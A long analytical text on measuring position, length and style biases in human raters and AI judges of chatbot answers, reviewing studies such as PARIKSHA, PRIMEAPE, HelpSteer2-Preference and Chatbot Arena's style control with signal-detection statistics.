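Researchers can't control a pair of chatbot answers as tightly as a pair of tones, but they can choose which answer comes first, how each one is written and, sometimes, which one is correct. They have run such experiments on both people and AI models acting as judges. Researchers can't infer the size of a bias in people from the same bias in an AI judge, so the two need separate estimates.

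### What an order swap can measure

Suppose a rater compares the same two responses twice, with the slots swapped the second time. Picking the same slot both times may reflect position bias or just inconsistency. If a rater with no position bias picks the response they generally prefer 72% of the time, and the two judgments are independent, they will pick the first slot twice on 20% of pairs (0.72 × 0.28) and the second slot twice on another 20%.

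When a rater judges each pair in both orders, a lean toward one position makes the share of pairs where they choose the first slot both times differ from the share where they choose the second slot both times. The ratio of the two shares measures the lean. Suppose coming first multiplies a response's odds of winning by m, and response X would beat response Y with odds q if position had no effect. The odds of choosing the first slot are then mq when X is there and m/q when Y is there. Their product, m², equals the chance of choosing the first slot twice divided by the chance of choosing the second slot twice. Because q cancels, the analyst doesn't need to know which response is better and can pool easy pairs with hard ones.

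The rater picks the first of two evenly matched responses with probability m/(1 + m). This corresponds to Φ(b) but tends to be further from 50%, because a bias toward one position is larger relative to the noise between two judgments of the same pair than to the noise in d′, which also includes differences between pairs.

### Human raters and order

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these tests with human raters, with about 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Workers in India, many from rural and marginalised communities, compared two anonymous responses on a smartphone, recorded a spoken reason for their choice, and could declare a tie. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. The researchers repeated a random 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped, and on average the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of them.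 The workers also showed no particular preference for option A or option B, and Watts and colleagues conclude that position bias was very low.

That conclusion holds for a bias that the workers share, but majority voting makes individual workers look more consistent than they are. Suppose each worker independently picks the generally preferred response 87% of the time. One worker would repeat a verdict after the swap only 77% of the time, while a majority of three would repeat it 91% of the time. Two workers with opposite biases can also cancel each other out, leaving the third to decide. The workers agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so individual workers could have varied a good deal even though the majority verdicts were stable.

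Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran a similar test on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 750 pairs of answers to general questions. They report how often human raters picked the first slot in both orders or the second slot in both orders, whichever was more common. The figure was 20% of pairs, against about 25% for random choice.

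The 20% figure is hard to interpret without the share for the other slot. Koo and colleagues treat the random rate as a threshold for bias, but a rater who chooses at random has no position bias. A rater with no position bias who picks the response that is better by their own standards 72% of the time would also score 20%. If the share for the other slot was also close to 20%, people had no position bias. If it was 5%, then m is 2, and people would pick the favoured slot on 67% of evenly matched pairs.

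In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), 15 trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of AI responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Excluding ties, they chose response A 58% to 64% of the time on every criterion except safety. A position bias b of 0.20 to 0.36 would produce those rates on evenly matched pairs, but they could also arise if the stronger model's response was usually in slot A. One person labelled each pair, in one order, so the labels cannot distinguish the two explanations.

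### AI judges and order

Mikhailov and colleagues showed the pairs in both orders to twelve AI judges. The table gives their results for seven of the twelve, and the last column is calculated from the first two with the m/(1 + m) formula.

| AI judge | First slot chosen in both orders | Second slot chosen in both orders | Verdict unchanged by the swap | Estimated first choices between evenly matched responses |
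|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% | 29% |

Across all twelve judges, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. Judges chose the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of decisions and the second slot in both orders on 4.2%. In the remaining 16%, a judge called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3 favored neither slot but still changed 22% of its verdicts, mostly to or from a tie. Each judge gave only one answer per prompt, so some of the changes would probably have happened even without a swap.

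The last column separates how strongly a judge leans from how often the lean decides the outcome. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same estimated lean, but it decided three times as many outcomes for Qwen2.5-7B, presumably because that model detects less difference between the responses. GPT-5 leans towards the second slot nearly as strongly as Llama leans towards the first, but this determined only about 7% of its decisions. The estimates assume that a judge's lean is the same for every language and criterion, which is only roughly true. The lean towards the first slot was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness, and more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French.

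Some AI judges favor one position much more strongly than any in this table. In an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. Every pair appeared in both orders. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed the 27 runs that recorded position. He counted an item as decided by content if the model picked the same text both times, and as decided by position if it picked the same slot both times. The share decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

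A judge with no position bias would also reach 40% if it were only moderately consistent, like the rater in the 72% example, so the median alone is not evidence of bias. The rates of choosing the first slot are better evidence. They ranged from 11% when GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries to 92% when Llama 3.1 70B judged Mixtral's product descriptions. GPT-3.5's bias was not stable, since two runs of one comparison on the same day gave first-slot rates of 11% and 49%.

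Position bias this large can create or hide other effects. It made Llama 3.1 70B appear biased against its own product descriptions, which it chose about 20 percentage points less often than it chose other models' descriptions. The model decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own text by position, compared with 26% of the others, and this pulled the rate at which it chose its own text towards 50%. Among the comparisons decided by content, it chose its own text 2 points more often than it chose other models' text.

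All of these models are old. The runs date from January 2025, and the judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested came out in 2025 or earlier. The GPT-4 figures from Koo and colleagues date from 2023 and are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 picked the first slot in both orders on 17% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 6%, which implies that it chose the first of two evenly matched responses about 63% of the time. ChatGPT's figures were 38% and 3%. GPT-5 favors the second slot, so a correction calibrated on one judge could increase the bias in its successor.

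### Estimating b for two AI judges

The simplest way to measure b would be to show a rater two identical responses, because the share of first choices is then Φ(b). Swapped pairs of different responses also give b, with a little more arithmetic. In *EduBench*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a swapped-pair test on GPT-4o and on QwQ, a reasoning model from the developer of Qwen, using answers to educational questions. Here X is the response that originally came first and Y is the other one.

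| AI judge | First slot chosen, X first | First slot chosen, Y first | b | Preference for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 873 of 990 (88%) | 742 of 990 (75%) | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| QwQ | 605 of 990 (61%) | 387 of 990 (39%) | 0.00 | 0.40 |

For GPT-4o, z(0.882) is 1.18 and z(0.749) is 0.67, and b is their average. Given two identical responses, it should pick the first about 82% of the time. The last column applies the d′ formula to the same two rates and measures how strongly the judge preferred the X responses as a group. It isn't d′ for correctness, because X was not always the better response.

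The two judges hardly differ on that measure. QwQ chose X in 61% of its verdicts over both orders and GPT-4o in only 57%, but the gap comes from GPT-4o's bias.

The number of independent pairs is uncertain, because the paper describes a sample of 200 but each row of its results adds up to 990. Even with 200 pairs, the standard error of GPT-4o's b would be about 0.08, so the lean is clear. Xu and colleagues responded by scoring each response separately instead of comparing pairs. They could have kept the comparisons by showing each pair in both orders and applying the correction, which would have required twice as many judgments.

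### Right answers that mostly sit in one slot

When the order isn't balanced, the share of first choices no longer measures position bias. Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) show how this happens with human raters in *PERSO*. They collected 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and formally credit any comment that changes their mind. Each test item pairs a credited comment with one that got a reply but no credit, and the rater chooses the more persuasive one. The task resembles an RLHF comparison in form, but the material differs because both comments are ordinary Reddit posts.

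Three computer science students each judged the same 20 pairs. The credited comment was in the second slot in most pairs. Suppose it was there in 14. A student with no bias towards either slot who is right 75% of the time would, on average, choose the first slot on 8 of the 20 pairs, and an analyst who took that 40% as a measure of bias would report a bias towards the second slot. Zamani and colleagues warn that the students' choices partly reflect where the right answers were.

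The AI models in the same study judged all 200 pairs, and the credited comment came first in half of them, so the share of pairs in which a model preferred the first comment can be read as a lean toward one position. Twelve of the fifteen model settings preferred the first comment 45% to 58% of the time, and the other three preferred the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. The models rated both comments on a four-point scale and could not give them the same rating, so these are not strictly forced choices.

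A related problem probably affects a recent claim about an AI judge. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, randomising the order every time. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a significant bias towards the first position. If A means whichever answer came first, a judge with a steady preference for one answer would have chosen A about half the time. But GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on each question were nearly unanimous, with a median of only 4% going against the majority. More likely, A names a particular answer, wherever it appeared, and the judge preferred the answers with that label.

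If so, the study is more useful as a measure of inconsistency. Across the two judges, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question, including any differences caused by the changing order. On a few questions the rate was much higher, up to 56%. Researchers who swap the order and collect only one judgment per order would attribute all of this inconsistency to the swap, so they should also repeat some pairs without swapping them.

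### Human raters and style

Wu and Aji put errors into answers to see whether evaluators would penalise them. The opposite experiment keeps the facts the same and changes the writing. Laurito and colleagues' study comes close to this, since it compared human and model descriptions of the same item, and it used human judges for some of the texts. People chose GPT-4's description of a product over the human one only 36% of the time. If the two descriptions were otherwise equally good, that corresponds to a preference for the human writing of about 0.5 standard deviations of evidence. Part of this preference could reflect content, since the writers may have picked out different selling points.

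Koo and colleagues tested cues unrelated to the responses. They falsely told raters that "85% believe" one of the two systems was better, or added an irrelevant remark, such as one saying that a system liked oranges and apples. People followed the invented majority on 47% of pairs and the irrelevant remark on 35%, where random choice would give 25%. These cues are cruder than the ones in real preference data, but the invented-majority result matters to developers who show raters what others chose.

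Researchers have measured response length far more often than they have manipulated it. Koo's raters chose the longer answer 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Watts and colleagues found that workers slightly preferred the longer response, and that this preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. They suspect that these much longer responses often contained gibberish, since many of the models struggled with Indian languages. In PRIMEAPE, annotators chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons.

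The longer answer may also have been the better one, so none of these three figures measures style bias by itself. They also come from different questions, since Koo and colleagues asked about coherence, while Mikhailov and colleagues averaged over five criteria, including naturalness, which length need not improve. The length-reversed comparisons in *JudgmentBench* come closer to isolating the effect of length.

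Watts and colleagues also read some of the choices and found that people tended to prefer friendlier responses, with good formatting, colloquial language and examples. That may be a sensible preference for someone with a question about posture or debit cards.

### AI judges and style

AI judges reacted to GPT-4's product descriptions in the opposite way from people. All five models in Laurito and colleagues' study preferred them to the human-written ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time. On the same assumptions as for people, these rates imply a shift of 1.0 to 2.3 standard deviations towards GPT-4's writing. The true shift is probably larger, since position bias moves the rates towards 50%. A developer who replaced human labellers with judges like these would collect different preferences, which favour the kind of text that models already produce.

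Żatuchin tested whether models prefer their own writing by comparing how often each model chose its own text with the rate predicted from the text's general appeal and the model's general taste. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.14). The design would have detected a 5-point effect 97% of the time. Mikhailov and colleagues instead compared each judge with the human annotators and with unrelated judges, and found a preference of 5 to 11 points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related response model. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7, which fits a preference for a particular style better than a preference for one developer's models.

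In PRIMEAPE, AI judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, 4.7 percentage points more often than people did on the same pairs. Ten of the twelve judges were above the human rate. For overall quality, the gap was zero when one response was less than 25% longer than the other, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. Across the rating criteria, the gap was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points. It reversed slightly in Hindi, where the human annotators preferred longer responses especially often.

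These gaps compare AI judges with human annotators, not with the true quality of the responses. If the annotators also gave length too much credit, the judges' style bias is larger than 4.7 points suggests. If the annotators skimmed long responses and missed good material in them, the bias is smaller. Mikhailov and colleagues don't attribute the gap to verbosity, because length and content vary together in their data.

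A preference that looks like a style bias may also be a judgment of quality. When Xu and colleagues asked QwQ to choose between answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek V3, an ordinary one, it chose R1's answer 914 times out of 1,014. GPT-4o split its choices almost evenly. They interpreted this as a bias of reasoning models towards one another. But their human annotator also rated R1's answers higher, averaging 8.7 out of 10 against 7.8 for V3. QwQ may therefore have been partly right, and GPT-4o, which had a strong position bias, may have been poor at telling the answers apart.

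Adding more AI judges does not remove a bias they share. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with one another (kappa of 0.46) more than with people (0.28), and on 8.9% of comparisons all five disagreed with the annotator. Most often, they named a winner where the annotator saw a tie. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

### Choices with a known answer

Zamani and colleagues' Reddit pairs have a known answer in the sense that the poster credited only one of the two comments. The three students' accuracies convert to d′ as follows.

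| Student | Accuracy on 20 pairs | d′ | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| B | 40% | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| C | 75% | 0.95 | 0.43 |

The standard errors are large, so the table shows little except that the students probably could not do much better than the machines. The students' average accuracy of 60% gives a d′ of 0.36. The standard error would be 0.23 if the 60 judgments were independent, but it is probably larger because all three students judged the same pairs. The estimate is compatible with no discrimination.

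The conversion also assumes that the students compared the two comments as the difference model describes, with normal evidence of equal spread, and that they had no position bias. Position bias matters more than usual here because most of the credited comments were in the second slot. A lean towards that slot would have raised a student's accuracy, and a lean towards the first would have lowered it. The formulas for H and F would correct for this, but with perhaps six pairs in one order, the correction would add more error than it removed.

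The comment marked correct is the one that changed the poster's mind, as long as it also had more upvotes. A student who picked the better argued comment could therefore be marked wrong because the poster found the other one more agreeable. So d′ measures how well the students predict the poster's reaction, which is closer to predicting a preference than to recognising a correct answer.

Comment length also complicates the results. Credited comments averaged 242 words and the others 155, and a rule that always picks the longer comment is right 65.5% of the time, which is more often than the students were on average and corresponds to a d′ of 0.56. A rater who prefers long comments gets the same benefit, whether or not they can recognise a persuasive one.

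The AI models' accuracy on all 200 pairs ranged from 60.5% to 76%, and the best model, a version of Qwen, has a d′ of 1.0. Zamani and colleagues then recalculated the accuracies without the 33 pairs in which the credited comment was about five or more times as long as the other. They conclude that length had a limited effect, since accuracy fell only modestly and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

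Their two sets of figures also show how the models did on the 33 removed pairs, in which the right answer is much longer. The models were right on 92% of these on average, a d′ of 2.0, and the best model got all of them right. On the remaining 167, they averaged 64%, a d′ of 0.5. The ranking is robust, as the researchers say, but the level of d′ depends heavily on how many pairs like the removed ones the sample contains. The filter also doesn't balance length, because it keeps pairs in which the wrong answer is much longer.

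A sound design would cross the two factors, so that the correct response is the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. With accuracies p₁ and p₂ in the two halves and no position bias,

d′ = [z(p₁) + z(p₂)]/√2

pull of length = [z(p₁) − z(p₂)]/√2

For the rater in the earlier style example, these formulas recover the original d′ of 1.0 and style pull of 0.7. They are the simplest form of the probit regression. Mikhailov and colleagues list one benchmark for reward models, RM-Bench, that supplies its pairs in several style variants. To apply the idea to human raters, a researcher would also need to randomise the order of the answers and use pairs whose answers someone has checked.

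Pairs that differ in truthfulness are scarcer than the volume of comparison data suggests. The PRIMEAPE annotators reported no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of comparisons, and in 98.8% of the Spanish ones. In about another 10% of comparisons, they preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another, so a single overall label would have hidden the conflict. If at most 28% of pairs differ in truthfulness, a researcher who needs 1,300 such pairs to measure d′ to within 0.1 has to start with at least 4,700.

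## What recorded preference votes can and cannot show

Most comparison labels come from released RLHF datasets and public voting sites, where nobody controlled the responses' length, order or correctness. These collections are far larger than the experiments, so even small patterns in them stand out from chance. Finding the cause of a pattern is harder, because the two responses usually differ in several ways and nobody recorded which one was correct.

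### A slot gap in a released dataset

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses independently. Annotators first rated both responses and then marked a preference on a six-step scale, from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better. The researchers kept the three most similar annotations for each task, averaged them and rounded the result. The rounded result favored Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, and was zero in the rest.

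Response 1 therefore won 46.7% of the about 7,100 decided tasks. This is more than five standard errors below 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two responses in every pair were equally good, the position bias b would be z(0.467), or −0.08, a slight lean towards the second slot.

Real pairs differ in quality, and a slight lean can't change the outcome when one response is clearly better, so it takes a larger lean to produce the same gap. If every pair were mixed, the order were random and d′ were 1, b would have to be about −0.105. That lean would lower accuracy from 76.0% to 75.9%, a drop a developer can safely ignore.

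These values of b describe the averaged labels. A majority vote of three independent annotators would enlarge a small shared lean by about half, and the averaging rule, which sets many split votes to zero, would probably enlarge it more. A single annotator's lean may therefore be smaller than these values.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Annotators may have a recency bias, so that the response they read later makes a stronger impression, or uneven sampling may have placed stronger models in the Response 2 slot more often. A modest imbalance would be enough to produce the gap without any position bias. If the stronger model filled the second slot in 60% of decided pairs and won two-thirds of its comparisons, Response 2 would win 53.3% of the time, which matches the data.

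The separate ratings show nearly the same gap, with Response 2 rated more helpful in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. A habit of ticking the second option in the final question would not explain this gap, but a recency bias could, because the annotators had both responses in front of them when they gave the ratings. Showing a few hundred of the pairs again in reverse order would have helped to determine whether the gap came from the order or from the responses themselves.

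### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known voting site. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for the preferred one and only then learns which models wrote them. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

In August 2024, the site's operators introduced "style control", described in *Does style matter?* by Li and colleagues (LMSYS, 2024). It adds four style terms (length, headings, bold text and lists) to the Bradley–Terry regression, each calculated as the difference between the two responses divided by their total. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore counts as 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% between answers of 20 and 40. A normalisation step then puts the four features on a common scale. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and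 colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which an AI model classified from very negative to very positive.

| Style terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emojis and tone | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

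If the normalisation divides each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that a response one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins 56% of the time. The corresponding figure for lists is 51%. The list coefficient falls by more than two-thirds once the regression includes length, much as the coefficient for bold text fell in the French votes.

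The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The site, now called Arena, still uses the method. According to the announcement of its leaderboard dataset, it publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The resulting votes favoured the left-hand response, and also models made by the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its regression for each effect when it started counting these votes in May, but did not publish the size of either.

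The term for the lean toward the left-hand answer is the intercept β₀ of the probit regression, applied only to this kind of vote. The company term is harder to interpret, because visitors may like an answer that matches the style of the conversation so far, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began. Arena treats the whole effect as a bias.

### The same votes from two different voters

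LMSYS acknowledges that style control is observational and that longer answers may also be better, as when they show their reasoning. Adjusting for each model's average strength does not remove this confounding, because the same model may reason carefully in one answer and not in the next.

Suppose two equally strong models produce only mixed pairs (one correct response and one incorrect), and the longer response is correct in 70% of them. One voter has a d′ of 1 and ignores length. Another cannot tell correct responses from incorrect ones but mildly prefers longer ones.

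| | Voter who judges correctness | Voter who likes length |
|---|---|---|
| d′ for correctness | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pull of length (standard deviations of evidence) | 0 | 0.37 |
| Chooses the longer response | 60% | 60% |
| Chooses the correct response | 76% | 54% |

The first voter picks the longer response 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.24), either by judging the pair correctly when the longer response is correct or by making a mistake when it is wrong. The second voter also picks it 60% of the time, whether or not it is correct. A regression on each voter's choices would give the same length coefficient, although the first voter has no style bias and the second chooses only by style. The voters differ only in the last row, which a voting site can't calculate without knowing the correct answers.

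The coefficients therefore describe which answers win, given the models that wrote them. They don't predict the effect of padding an answer, or show whether length was a sign of quality in the answers people saw. LMSYS planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting, which would show what padding does. Finding out whether length was a sign of quality would also require someone to check the answers.

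In one of the tone results, style was probably part of what people had asked for. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", to which a polite answer is a bad one. Very positive answers also beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this raw rate includes the effects of all other differences between the answers and the models that wrote them. In the regression that adjusts for model, length and formatting, no tone coefficient is larger than 0.043.

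A coefficient estimated on one kind of question may also be wrong for another. Arena's staff noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers and ordinary chat differently, so they went back to the plain Bradley–Terry ranking as the default for search.

Closer agreement with human votes does not prove that a correction has removed a bias. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) predicts what an AI judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. But Chatbot Arena had no style control then, so its ranking included whatever effect length had on human voters. This suggests length distorted the AI judge's ranking more than the human one, which fits the gap between AI judges and people in PRIMEAPE.

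### Biases that a site's operators acknowledge

In *compar:IA*, the French site's operators say they expect voters to favour longer, more confident and more conversational answers, and ones with more emojis, but they cannot measure these biases. In Chatbot Arena, however, the emoji coefficient was almost zero (−0.004) once the regression included length and tone, although French voters may differ.

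They also suspect that waiting times matter because faster answers seem more fluent or reliable. The site tries to limit this effect by showing both answers at the same time. Scale AI instead adjusts its ranking for loading time.

Some people probably vote without reading both answers. If a fifth of the votes were guesses and the other voters had a d′ of 1, overall accuracy would fall from 76% to 71% and the apparent d′ to 0.77. Without known answers, the only visible effect of the guesses would be to make the models look more alike than they are. Visitors are volunteers, many of whom come through schools and universities, and they may ask short questions to test a model rather than bring real tasks. The operators note that comparisons "may obscure absolute quality", which is the missing zero point described earlier.

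Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting by replacing some of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. They then recalculated the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st.

Random votes pull every win rate slightly towards 50%. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons would win 59% if a tenth of the votes were random. The model that rose five places had fallen two places when 5% of the votes were random, so chance probably caused much of the movement. Each model had only about 1,700 comparisons on average, and a small change can reorder closely matched models. Arena now reports each model's rank with a range of plausible ranks based on the scores' confidence intervals.

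### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between raters reflects accuracy only under strict assumptions. If two raters judge mixed pairs, make independent errors and are each right with probability p on every pair, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Raters who are right 84% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.4, would agree on 73% of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues reported about that rate among their labelers in 2022. But raters who discriminate much worse can agree just as often.

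| How both raters choose | Agreement | Accuracy | d′ from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 84% of the time on every pair, with independent errors | 73% | 84% | 1.4 |
| Always right on the easy 46% of pairs, guess on the rest | 73% | 73% | 0.9 |
| Pick the formatted response 84% of the time, and formatting is unrelated to correctness | 73% | 50% | 0 |
| Same, but the wrong response always has the formatting | 73% | 16% | −1.4 |

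The raters in the last two rows share a taste, so they make the same errors. Agreement is the same in the first and last rows because the formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p.

Agreement puts a ceiling on accuracy, because whenever two raters disagree about a mixed pair, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 27% of mixed pairs, their average error rate is at least 13.5%, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 86.5%. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. Low agreement on mixed pairs therefore proves that at least one rater makes many errors, but high agreement is compatible with either high or low accuracy. The ceiling does not apply directly to the published agreement rates, because they include pairs with no correct answer.

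The accuracy implied by an agreement rate depends on whether the raters are equally skilled. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. If the researchers had always been right, the crowdworkers' accuracy would have been about 63%. If both groups had been equally accurate, with independent errors, each group would have been right about 76% of the time.

An analyst can also raise agreement by discarding data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators was 0.489, measured by a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar annotations for each task and removed tasks where even these were far apart, and to 0.878 after they removed tasks that averaged to zero. This filtering did not make the annotators any better. If five people each guess on a two-way choice,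 at least three will always give the same answer, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement from guesswork alone.

The filtering may still have improved the training data, since labels on which annotators disagree are more likely to be noise. RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with the better response fixed in advance, provides better evidence. Reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on the filtered comparisons alone scored 91.5% to 92.7%. The underlying language model scored 84.0% without this training, so most of the score may not come from the labels. A reward model can also be more accurate than its raters, because their independent mistakes partly cancel over thousands of labels. The score therefore does not measure the annotators' d′ either.

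Low agreement can also be misleading, because careful raters with different tastes can disagree as much as careless ones when a question has no correct answer. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to evaluate answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification, but their agreement on five qualities ranged from a kappa of −0.12 to 0.27.

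This makes careless votes hard to find. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each person ranks the models overall, since people who disagree about single answers often agree on the overall ranking. Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns since September 2025. Compar:IA has only short-term session identifiers, so there is little to compare for each person.

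### How many votes it takes

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many votes are needed to detect that people prefer one model to another. The preference margin δ is the difference between a model's win rate and 50%, leaving out ties. To have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of votes must be about

n = 2.63/δ²

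Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Lee applied the formula to the 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes.

| Model pairs on Chatbot Arena | Margin | Win rate of the preferred model | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 | 58% | 395 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 | 69% | 73 |
| Median | 0.321 | 82% | 26 |

Only six of the 34 pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less, and half would need no more than 26 votes, so these figures don't support the description in Lee's abstract of most comparisons as having small margins. Lee attributes the large median to selection, since pairs with a clear winner attracted more votes. Small margins were more common on a site for comparing computer code, where 41% of comparisons had a margin of 0.10 or less.

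Lee recommends curated prompts for small budgets because they should produce larger margins. But on MT-Bench, the curated benchmark in the paper, margins were smaller than on Chatbot Arena at all three percentiles. MT-Bench has only 15 pairs of models, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

A large margin between two models need not reflect correctness. Suppose that model A answers a share a of questions correctly and model B a share b_B, that voters choose correctly on a share p of mixed pairs, and that they split evenly on all other pairs. Mixed pairs where A is right outnumber those where B is right by a − b_B, as a share of all pairs. The margin is therefore

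δ = (a − b_B)(p − ½)

If A is right 90% of the time and B 85%, and voters have a d′ of 1, A's expected share of the votes exceeds one half by 0.05 × 0.26, or 0.013. Detecting that margin would take about 15,500 votes. It would still take about 4,200 if voters always chose the correct answer when only one of the two was correct.

Suppose the two models are equally accurate but only one uses headings and bold text, and this formatting adds 0.7 standard deviations of evidence in its favor, as in the earlier example. On evenly matched pairs, the formatted model wins 69% of the time, and 73 votes are enough to detect the difference. Detecting a five-point difference in accuracy would take many more votes.

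Arena says its users have cast more than 82 million votes. That many votes can reveal very small margins, but a margin still combines accuracy, style and everything else voters respond to. More votes make the estimate of the margin more precise, but they don't separate the effects of these factors.

Errors that voters share don't average out. Lee calculates that detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent votes. If all the votes had a correlation of just 0.001 with one another, no number would be enough. Lee found no sign of such a correlation in the Chatbot Arena data, but the test only compared votes on the same prompt, and over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models. So the test could hardly have found any correlation, and it could not detect a taste shared by all voters.

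Checked answers for about 1,300 mixed pairs, the number calculated earlier, would add more information about discrimination than millions of further votes.

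## Studies that collect both comparisons and single-answer judgments

With checked answers, researchers can estimate d′ from comparisons, but not the criterion, because a vote for one response doesn't show whether the voter would have approved of either one. To learn that, they also have to ask about each response separately. Several studies have collected both kinds of judgment, usually to find out which works better.

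### Preferences between equally rated answers

A rating from 1 to 5 is a single-answer judgment with four criteria instead of one, each separating two neighbouring scores. Two responses get the same score when their evidence falls between the same two criteria, even if one is somewhat better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated both responses before choosing between them. Wang and colleagues found an overall preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

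They conclude that comparisons can separate responses more finely than ratings do. That is plausible, but guessing could produce a similar figure, because the overall preference averages only the three most similar annotations. If annotators saw no difference and guessed between the two "slightly better" options, at least three would agree 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four and always with five, so 45.5% is within the range that guessing allows. It would be better evidence if a second group of annotators picked the same winners.

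The difference in helpfulness scores correlated strongly with the preference (0.90). But annotators rated the responses with both in view and chose between them immediately afterwards, so each judgment may have influenced the other. The ratings therefore don't show how annotators would have judged a response on its own.

Wang and colleagues did not keep the "neither response is valid" labels, which would have shown how often annotators found both responses unusable. They report that fewer than 10% of tasks had under three usable annotations because annotators skipped the task or chose "neither". That percentage doesn't set a limit on the number of "neither" labels, since a task sent to five annotators could lose two and still have three.

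### When both answers are hallucinated

*PARIKSHA* gives clearer evidence on pairs in which both answers are bad. Its workers compared responses and also rated 2,880 of them individually for grammar, task quality and hallucination (invented content presented as fact). Watts and colleagues used these ratings to find the pairs in which people had judged both answers to be hallucinated. The human verdict still favored one answer in 53% of these pairs, and the AI judge, GPT-4-32K, picked a winner in 87%.

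A worker can reasonably prefer one hallucinated answer to another, because it may be better written or closer to the truth. But a developer who saw only the comparisons would have recorded a "preferred" answer in each of these cases. Ties don't identify the bad pairs either, because workers had a single tie option for responses that were "equally good/bad".

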